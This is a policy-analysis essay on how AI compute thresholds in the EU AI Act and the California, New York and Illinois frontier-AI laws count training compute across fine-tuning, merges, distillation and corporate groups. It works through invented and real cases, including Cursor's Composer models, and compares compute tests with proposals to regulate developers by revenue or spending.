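| 8 × 10^25 (Alder) | Never, because the base isn't covered | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 (25%) | 4 × 10^25 (33%) |
| 1 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^25 (3%) | 3.3 × 10^26 (33%) |

The two thresholds are close for base models just over 10^26 and far apart for much larger ones. With a fixed amount, a modifier needs to know only that the base model is covered, not the original compute figure. But as models grow, it takes less and less text to cross a fixed threshold. The bill allowed for this by letting a state agency change the number starting in 2027.

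The gap in Alder's row is more serious. Even 9 × 10^25 operations of further training by Birch wouldn't have made Alder's model a covered model by the fine-tuning route. A regulator could have argued that Birch's model met the main definition instead, because that definition included a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and didn't specify who did the training. But the bill defined a developer as a person who trained a model with enough compute or fine-tuned a covered model past the line. With 3 × 10^25 operations, Birch had done neither, so the model would have been over the threshold but had no developer, as under SB 53.

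### Leaving out what anyone can download

Casper and colleagues propose leaving open resources out of the count, which would give Birch's model a total of 3 × 10^25. One reason they give is that the records behind open models are poor. They also argue that open resources already provide a "zero-effort capability floor", which would mean that Birch contributes only what its own training adds, because everyone already has Alder's model.

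This is a good argument for the retailer but a weaker one for Birch. Training that starts from Alder's weights produces a much more capable model than the same training from random weights, so a figure of 3 × 10^25 greatly understates the capability of the model Birch is selling. If that model can do dangerous things that Alder's couldn't, the fact that Alder supplied most of the compute doesn't reduce the danger.

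The exception Casper and colleagues suggest for a developer's own recent releases would last only for a limited time, such as six months. If Alder continued training its own model four months after releasing it, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, compared with 3 × 10^25 if it waited eight months. Waiting has drawbacks, because competitors can use the model in the meantime and it is getting older, but a company with a new base model ready every half year could plan around the rule.

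They also define a developer to include several legal entities in a formal partnership. If Alder and Birch had formally agreed to split the work, they would be one developer and the whole 1.1 × 10^26 would count. The definition would not cover an informal understanding, but it is still better than SB 53's "person", which doesn't mention joint work.

Casper and colleagues recognise that modest further work on a very capable open model can change its capabilities substantially. They suggest that regulators may want a special rule for such cases and mention SB 1047's fine-tuning test as an example, but they don't recommend how to design the rule.

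### Cursor's Composer models

For some time the one-third rule seemed unlikely to apply in practice, because fine-tuning usually took a tiny fraction of the original compute. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes an AI code editor, confirmed that it had built its new coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI in Beijing. Cursor did so after users found references to Kimi and pressed the company to explain them, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model went into the base model, and the rest into Cursor's own training.

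In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes two phases of that training. Cursor first continued pre-training on a data mix that emphasised code, then ran large-scale reinforcement learning in a setting that closely imitated its editor.

If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor used three times as much compute as the base model, which is nine times the EU's one-third threshold. Even if three-quarters of Cursor's compute went on generating attempts and only the compute that updated the weights counted, Cursor would still have used 75% as much as the base, more than double the threshold. Robinson's estimate also implies that Cursor knew or could estimate the base's compute, so it would have trouble claiming the fallback for unknown figures. The fallback is normally stricter, so it wouldn't help Cursor anyway.

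Cursor went further with Composer 2.5, which followed in May. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Cursor used the same recipe on the same open weights. handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, put Cursor's share of the total compute at 85%, which would be 5.7 times the compute used for the base model. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* divides the remaining 15% equally between Kimi K2.5 and an earlier model, Kimi K2. BestHub is a weak source, but the split would make sense if Moonshot had built K2.5 on K2. Cursor would be far over the threshold whichever of the two counted as the original model.

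In the EU, Cursor would therefore normally be the provider of both models. The Commission doesn't count a model as general-purpose if it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, but its examples are models that transcribe speech or play chess. An assistant that plans work, reads instructions and writes software does a much wider range of tasks. Selling the models only inside its own editor wouldn't exempt Cursor either, because the Commission treats a company that builds its own model into its product as having placed that model on the market. As a provider, Cursor would have to publish a summary of the data it added, which *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists as undisclosed for Composer 2.5.

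The reported percentages are ratios, so they don't show whether either model passes a compute threshold. They do show how much compute the base would have needed for that to happen:

| Question | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model over 10^25 in total? | Yes, if the base took more than 2.5 × 10^24 | Yes, if the base took more than 1.5 × 10^24 |
| Is the model over 10^26 in total? | Yes, if the base took more than 2.5 × 10^25 | Yes, if the base took more than 1.5 × 10^25 |
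| Is Cursor's own compute over 10^26? | Yes, if the base took more than 3.3 × 10^25 | Yes, if the base took more than 1.8 × 10^25 |

In the gap between the last two rows, the model would be a frontier model in California, but Cursor, on the better reading of SB 53, would not be a frontier developer. The gap is narrow because Cursor did most of the training itself. It is very wide for a company like Birch, which added much less compute than it inherited. If Birch's own compute stays at three-eighths of the base model's, Birch's model passes 10^26 when the base has used just over 7 × 10^25, but Birch's own compute doesn't pass 10^26 until the base has used about 2.7 × 10^26.

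## Which developers each reading covers, and laws that regulate the developer instead

Cursor's position under each law depends on which compute a regulator adds up. The table below applies the four readings to five of the earlier invented cases. "Both" means the total exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25 and the American state laws' threshold of 10^26.

| Case | Last-run | Weight-lineage | Commission | Full-lineage |
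|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged training (the reasoning version) | 4 × 10^25: over 10^25 only | 1.1 × 10^26: over both | 1.1 × 10^26: over both | 1.1 × 10^26: over both |
| Merge of two copies of a shared base | 1 × 10^25 at most: over neither | 8 × 10^25: over 10^25 only | 8 × 10^25: over 10^25 only | 8 × 10^25: over 10^25 only |
| Five models behind a router | 4 × 10^25 each: over 10^25 only | 4 × 10^25 each: over 10^25 only | 4 × 10^25 each: over 10^25 only | 4 × 10^25 each: over 10^25 only |
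| Distilled student | 3 × 10^25: over 10^25 only | 3 × 10^25: over 10^25 only | 4 × 10^25: over 10^25 only | 2.4 × 10^26: over both |
| Outside modifier (Birch) | 3 × 10^25: over 10^25 only | 1.1 × 10^26: over both | 1.1 × 10^26: over both | 1.1 × 10^26: over both |

The merged model's total counts the shared base once. None of the four readings adds together the router's five models, which would total 2 × 10^26, because each reading follows the history of one set of weights.

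Nearly all the results at 10^25 are the same only because the figures are large. If every figure were ten times smaller, each "over both" would become "over 10^25 only" and each "over 10^25 only" would become "over neither". The readings would then disagree at the EU threshold in the same way that the table shows for the American laws.

The weight-lineage and Commission readings give the same result in all five cases. They differ only when counting the compute spent generating private training data puts a model over the threshold. If that compute is 25% of the rest, as Epoch AI estimated for phi-4, this happens in the EU only when the model's weight-lineage total is between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25. The Commission and full-lineage readings are much further apart. For students with the same proportions as the one in the table, the full-lineage total is six times the Commission's, so the two readings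 give different results under California's threshold whenever the Commission total is between 1.7 × 10^25 and 10^26.

### How far public estimates can go

Real companies are harder to place because few of them publish their training compute. Epoch AI rates the estimates in its database by how far off they could be. Its 90% confidence interval extends by a factor of 3 in either direction for an estimate marked Confident, 10 for Likely and 31 for Speculative.

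With those factors it is easy to work out which estimates are too uncertain to place a model on one side of a threshold:

| Rating | Can't settle 10^25 if the estimate is between | Can't settle 10^26 if the estimate is between |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3.3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 |
| Likely | 10^24 and 10^26 | 10^25 and 10^27 |
| Speculative | 3.2 × 10^23 and 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^24 and 3.1 × 10^27 |

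The choice of reading changes the totals in the first table by at most a factor of eight, and usually by less than a factor of four. For a model with a Speculative rating, the uncertainty in the estimate is much larger than that. Outsiders therefore often can't tell whether the choice of reading matters for a given company, though the company can tell from its own logs.

The estimates also depend on a choice of reading. Epoch AI explains in its essay with writers from Google DeepMind that it counts pre-training and post-training compute but not synthetic data generation. This is closest to the weight-lineage reading, so a total in the Commission's sense would be higher, by an amount that outsiders usually can't estimate.

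### Meta, DeepSeek, Cursor and OpenAI

Developers of open models are the easiest to classify, because several have published their models' parameter and training token counts. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's own figure. A third of that is still 1.3 × 10^25, so the model exceeds the EU threshold throughout the Confident range.

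Meta is also over that threshold on the last-run reading. The chat version's last run was a much smaller fine-tuning stage, which alone would be far below 10^25. But Meta also released the base model, whose last run was the pre-training itself. The last-run reading puts a company below the threshold only if the law ignores its base model.

DeepSeek reported that V3, also from 2024, uses 37 billion active parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and three times as much is still just under 10^25. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model, from V3's base, and Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning added about a fifth as much compute. This brings the total to about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the top of the range to slightly over the EU threshold. To pass 10^25 on the Commission reading, DeepSeek would have had to use another 6 × 10^24 FLOP to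 generate private data, nearly twice what it used to pre-train V3, which seems unlikely.

No recent model is safely below the thresholds on a strict full-lineage reading. Web text contains the output of many chatbots, and their compute would count toward the total of any model trained on that text. Even DeepSeek would probably be over 10^26 on this reading.

Cursor is the clearest real case of a company near the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. Moonshot reported that Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If Kimi K2.5 inherited at least that much and accounts for a quarter of Composer 2's compute, as Lee Robinson said, Composer 2's total is at least 1.2 × 10^25. But Robinson said "about a quarter", and if the real share were 30%, the same base compute would give a total of 9.9 × 10^24. Extra training between K2 and K2.5 would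 raise the total. On these figures, Cursor's own compute is between 7 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24, so whether a regulator counts the inherited compute could decide whether the model is over the threshold.

OpenAI is the hardest developer to classify. It has published no training compute for GPT-5 or for GPT-4.5, the larger model it released earlier in 2025. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, so a developer's newest model can have a lower total than an older one, but this comparison doesn't establish whether either model is above or below 10^26. Even GPT-4's total is uncertain. The usual figure is about 2 × 10^25, but Epoch AI rates its own estimate Speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training. Taken literally, that rating means the total could be anywhere from 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26.

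A single compute figure for GPT-5 would also be ambiguous because the product launched as a fast model and a slower reasoning model behind a router. Under all four readings, each set of weights has its own total.

| Developer and model | Estimate | Against 10^25 | Against 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Over on every reading | Probably below, except on a strict full-lineage reading |
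| DeepSeek, V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below on the last-run and weight-lineage readings, probably on the Commission's | Below, except on a strict full-lineage reading |
| Cursor, Composer 2 (2026) | Roughly 1.2 × 10^25 or more | Depends on the reading, and too close to call | Probably below, with the same exception |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (2025) | None published; less than GPT-4.5 | Probably over | Unknown |

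The entry for OpenAI at 10^25 is an inference. It would be surprising if OpenAI's main model in 2025 had used less compute than Meta's did in 2024, but no published figure rules it out. The entries for Meta and DeepSeek are for models from 2024, so they are weak evidence of where either developer stands in late 2026.

The last-run reading may become less unusual over time. According to the same 2025 essay by Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers, compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. If a final stage of reinforcement learning uses more than half of the total compute, the last-run and weight-lineage totals differ by less than a factor of two.

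### One model is enough

If one of a company's models is clearly over 10^26 operations, California's law covers the company however much compute is counted for its other models. The choice of reading then changes only the duties that apply to each model.

Suppose training GPT-4.5 took more than 10^26 operations and training GPT-5 took fewer. OpenAI would be a frontier developer because of the older model, but a release like GPT-5 today would need no transparency report, even though customers would mostly be using the newer model. California's definition refers to a person who "has trained" a frontier model and sets no time limit, so OpenAI would stay a frontier developer even if it never trained another model that large. The engrossed Illinois bill uses the phrase "trains, or initiates the training of", so it is less clear how long a company stays covered after its last large run.

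For a company that is already over the line, the duties divide roughly like this under the state laws:

| Duty | Who has it | Would another reading change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Not the duty itself, but which models the framework must apply to |
| Publish a transparency report | Frontier developers, for each new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes, the number of reports |
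| Send summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers, normally every three months | Only which models the summaries cover |
| Report critical safety incidents | Frontier developers | Yes, for incidents with a model near the line |
| Protect whistleblowers (California and Illinois) | Frontier developers | No |

The Illinois bill encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving foundation models that are not frontier models. So if a distilled student with 4 × 10^25 FLOP behind it caused a serious incident, its developer would have to report the incident only under the full-lineage reading.

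The EU's rules apply to each model separately, so a provider that trains one model with more than 10^25 FLOP doesn't automatically have systemic-risk duties for its other models. The reading of "one model" therefore changes how many models a large laboratory must report to the Commission and assess.

For a company whose best model is near the threshold, the reading can determine whether it counts as a frontier developer. The staged-training developer is one if its stages count together but not if they count separately. Such companies may be rare now. Crowell & Moring put the number of models over 10^26 in 2026 at a handful, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As the number grows, the largest laboratories will be further above the threshold, and more of the disputed cases will involve companies that are new to it. Some will be foreign, since the firm reads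 the state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois.

### The $500 million revenue test

The three state laws also have a test that applies to the company, not to any model. Under California's law, New York's amended act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* gives the same revenue figure for the signed law. The law firm expects it to affect companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

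The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill before its final votes, lists the increase in this figure from $100 million to $500 million among the changes made in response to opponents. Another change required only a lighter transparency report from smaller frontier developers.

Under New York's act and the engrossed Illinois bill, civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that meet the revenue test. A smaller frontier developer must still publish a report, but those penalties don't apply if it fails to.

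Revenue is a poor measure of what a company can build. A start-up that raises $2 billion from investors, has almost no customers and trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it needs no safety framework. If its revenue jumps to $3 billion the next year, it becomes a large frontier developer only in the year after that, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. Under the Illinois bill, it then has at least 90 more days before it must hire an outside auditor. The delay would be longest for fast-growing companies, which are the kind the law is about.

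### Why splitting a project between subsidiaries mostly fails

A company might try to avoid meeting these tests by dividing itself up. All three laws define an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. If a group with $20 billion in revenue sets up a subsidiary with no revenue of its own, and the subsidiary trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the group's revenue counts toward the subsidiary's total, so the subsidiary is a large frontier developer from the beginning.

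The rule depends on control, which the definitions sections of the three laws don't explain. An investor that owns 30% of the start-up and rents it all the chips it uses might not control it, in which case the investor's revenue wouldn't count.

The affiliate rule pools only revenue, so it doesn't stop a company from dividing compute between subsidiaries. In the earlier example, one subsidiary trained a base model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and another added 3 × 10^25. In both the New York and Illinois laws, "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so the two subsidiaries count as one person that has used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. California's list of definitions, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, doesn't define "person", so a court there would have to reach the same result another way.

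The New York and Illinois wording can also reach companies with different owners. If Alder and Birch agreed that Alder would stop training at 8 × 10^25 operations and Birch would finish the training, they would be acting in concert even without a contract. This is broader than the approach of Casper and colleagues, who would count formal partnerships as one developer. The wording wouldn't cover Birch if it had only downloaded Alder's weights. Casper and colleagues say detailed standards will have to address crowdsourced and federated training, where many parties share the work. A hospital that trains one expert for a shared model like FlexOlmo might be acting in concert with every other contributor.

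New York also requires large frontier developers to file a statement of ownership every two years and whenever ownership of the model changes. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Illinois has a similar rule with yearly renewal. These lists would help a regulator trace a corporate group, but a company that has hidden its size won't file one.

### The proposal to regulate the developer

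All these laws still begin with a model, because a company is a frontier developer only if some model passed 10^26. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose starting with the company instead. Their sample wording covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plan to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and say lawmakers could also use spending on compute alone.

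Their best argument for regulating the developer is that most questions about what counts as one model would stop mattering. Companies fine-tune, combine and build on existing models, so a law that requires disclosures for each "new" model has to define "new". A broad definition would require a full report for every small tweak, and a narrow one could leave out changes that matter. They suggest requiring a covered company to report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its models. It would also report any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious added risk, whether the company calls the result a new model, an update or a new product. The developer of the Heron family would then have to report Heron Code's hacking ability whether or not Heron Code counted as a separate model.

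Casper and colleagues suggested regulating developers or model families for a similar reason: two models that differ by a little fine-tuning often behave alike, so testing both may be redundant. But they note exceptions, which a rule for developers has to catch. A report every few months will include them only if the company looks for them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe counting problems that no reading solves. If models keep learning after release, a rule that counted all training might have to include the compute used to serve customers, which would put almost any popular model over the threshold. A company could also use a frontier model to discover a better architecture, then train a new model on it with compute below the threshold. The new model would owe much of its ability to the frontier model without inheriting its weights or training data. The Commission's guidelines exclude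 compute that only produces knowledge, so the frontier model's training would not count toward the new model's total.

Some risks don't come from any single model. A developer could let a rival government steal a valuable training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two of its models might be dangerous only in combination, for example if one can act independently and the other knows about biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, so American law regulates many financial firms themselves. But a manufacturer's actions rarely make a drug more dangerous after it ships, so regulators approve drugs one at a time.

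The comparison with banks is persuasive for the duties, but less so for the test of who has them. A spending test also requires someone to decide what counts, such as whether research spending includes the salaries of product engineers, the price of chips the company also uses to serve customers, or data that several teams share. Accountants have more practice with such questions than engineers have with counting FLOP, which is an advantage, but a company near $1 billion would have the same reason to shift costs as a company near 10^26 FLOP has to shift compute.

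A spending test set at $1 billion would settle the disputes in the five invented cases by excluding all five developers, unless they also spent heavily on staff and experiments. At Pistillo and Villalobos's rate of $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, the compute in those cases would cost between $30 million for Birch and $240 million for the student and its teacher together.

### Small firms and firms with little AI work

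Ball and Ramakrishnan take the risk of missing small firms seriously, because dangerous abilities may spread until models well behind the frontier can help someone make a biological weapon. The findings in another bill before the Illinois General Assembly likewise state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

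R1-Zero shows that a developer can greatly improve a model on a moderate budget. According to Epoch AI, its score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Neither a 10^26 threshold nor a $1 billion test is designed to find a company that makes such gains at low cost.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that regulating the largest developers would still be necessary in such a world, even if it were not enough. They admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. Strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They favour heavy spending on protecting critical infrastructure, partly with frontier models.

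The objection also applies to compute thresholds, and more strongly for large companies. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1's release, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think the small models were probably below 10^26. A developer test would cover these models because OpenAI made them. It would also cover a system of dozens of small models working in parallel, which thresholds on single models handle badly. Small independent firms would remain outside both kinds of rule.

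Some ways of regulating developers would cover large firms that do little AI work. A law that applied to every company with more than $500 million in revenue that trained a model would cover supermarkets and airlines. The state laws avoid this because they apply the compute test first, although Curl's reading of California's law would still cover some of these firms. A test based on AI research spending also avoids it, since a retailer that spends $1 million on fine-tuning would fall far below the threshold. A company that spends billions on something narrow, such as self-driving cars, is harder to classify. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording covers only research that aims at a wide range of intellectual tasks, so it would exclude such a company. Applying that wording means judging how general a project is, much as the AI Act does when it defines a general-purpose model.

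### Using compute to choose the companies

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept much of this and still use a threshold to choose which companies to regulate. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes much the same case as Heim and Koessler, that compute is fairly easy to verify and that a high threshold exempts small developers without a separate test. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that large-scale pre-training needs scarce chips and energy, which a government can track to identify who is doing it. That advantage weakens if companies make more of their progress in other ways.

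Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers reach a similar position, though they start from the view that compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. They list regulating organisations as one way to rely on it less. But they note that training compute can be compared across organisations, and like Heim and Koessler they think it could still identify which models deserve scrutiny, which requires much less precision than predicting what each model can do.

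Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a law that combines the two. It would cover every company with a model that used more than 10^26 FLOP or cost at least $100 million in compute, and it would regulate all the company's risky activities. They think this could be a sensible intermediate step, although it would keep some of the drawbacks of a threshold on models. Lawmakers could also cover only companies with both a large model and a large yearly budget. One reason against requiring both is that a developer can lower cost by raising compute, or the reverse, which is why Casper and colleagues want each to trigger duties independently. For example, data written by people is expensive but takes no compute, while data generated by models is cheap but takes a lot.

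This combined version makes the choice of reading less important. A regulator needs an exact count for every model near the threshold if the rule applies to each model, but only one model clearly over the threshold if the rule applies to companies. A laboratory with a model at 5 × 10^26 is covered however its merges and students are counted, so the disputes affect only companies whose largest model is within a few multiples of the threshold.

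California, New York and Illinois already have laws that mostly regulate the developer. One model is enough to bring a company under these laws, and large developers must then send summaries of the risks from internal use every few months, whether or not they have announced a new model. The transparency report is the main duty that still depends on what counts as a new or substantially modified model. A periodic report on everything the company has released would remove that dependence, but regulators might not learn about a dangerous release for months unless the law also required prompt notice of big changes. The law would then have to define a big change, and companies would still be the first to judge whether they had made one.

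Other ways of regulating companies also need a test for which companies they cover. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, discusses a self-regulatory organisation for AI. This would be an industry body, supervised by a federal agency, whose rules would have the force of law for all frontier AI developers. A company that didn't want to join could dispute its compute total, as it can under the state laws.
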